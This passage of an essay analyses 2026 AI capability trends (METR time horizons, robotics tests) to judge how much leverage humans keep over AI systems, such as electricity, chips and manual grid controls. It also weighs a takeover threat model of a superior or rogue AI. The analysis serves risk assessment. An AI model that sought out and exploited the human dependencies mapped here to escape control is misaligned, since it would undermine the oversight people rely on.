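METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks whose answers a computer can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

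The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons, because METR had to estimate how long most of the tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

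Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from tasks that take humans 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time for AI time horizons can therefore hide changes in how fast AI is really improving.

AI systems' time horizons are far shorter on ordinary work than METR's chart suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. As Faisal reports them, models completed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap probably comes from the way METR scores tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR acknowledges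 that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

Models also do worse when a task depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) had six models try tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

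Judgement may be the most valuable thing people can still offer in computer work, but they may not keep this advantage for long. Every model was "clearly below the bar" on METR's test-design task a year earlier, but Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". METR has too few such tasks to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

### Work with hands

An AI that could do everything on a computer would still need someone to replace a burnt-out transformer. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept in a factory that people had designed and maintained. If each step of a twenty-step repair had the same success rate and mistakes couldn't be corrected, the repair would succeed only about 44% of the time.

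In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A simulated robot does not have to deal with rusted bolts or worn-out joints. Neither this test nor the previous one required a robot to repair a power line, install a chip-making machine or build another robot.

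AI systems still depend on people to keep them running. A system that completed every project in the Remote Labor Index would still have an independence (Mohseni's *θ*) close to zero if nobody maintained its electricity supply, because its output would soon stop. Electricians, power-station operators and chip engineers therefore have the most leverage over AI in 2026, while designers and programmers have less.

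### How fast the levers are shrinking

No AI system in 2026 is the vastly superior agent that the argument describes. None has irresistible power in Hobbes's sense, because people acting together could cut off the electricity and chips they all need. Salib and Goldstein classify AI systems by how reliably people can control them, and the systems of 2026 have at most moderate power under that classification.

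Of the things humans can still withhold, computer work is losing its trading value fastest. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Two more doublings would take it past 100%, so that growth rate cannot last, but the score could approach the limit soon. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to a 2,000-hour working year in about 22 months, though only for tasks whose answers a computer can check.

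Sabotage power is probably shrinking more slowly, but the two robot tests measure different things, so they do not give a rate. Faster AI research could also speed up robotics. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year away. Even then, someone or something would have to build the robots and factories. Companies usually take several years to build a chip factory, and better designs would not eliminate all of that time.

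Some leverage depends more on what people decide than on what AI can do. Developers choose whether to publish a model's weights, and they can't withdraw the model once they do. Governments can prepare for an attack by a rogue AI, as the participants in RAND's exercise recommended. Towns can go on refusing data centres, or accept them in return for jobs and taxes.

Power companies could keep manual controls and staff who know how to use them, even after AI runs the grid better than people do. But a company that spent $2 million a year on operators it seldom needed would be paying alone for protection that everyone shared, so it would have good reason to dismiss them unless the law required it to keep them.
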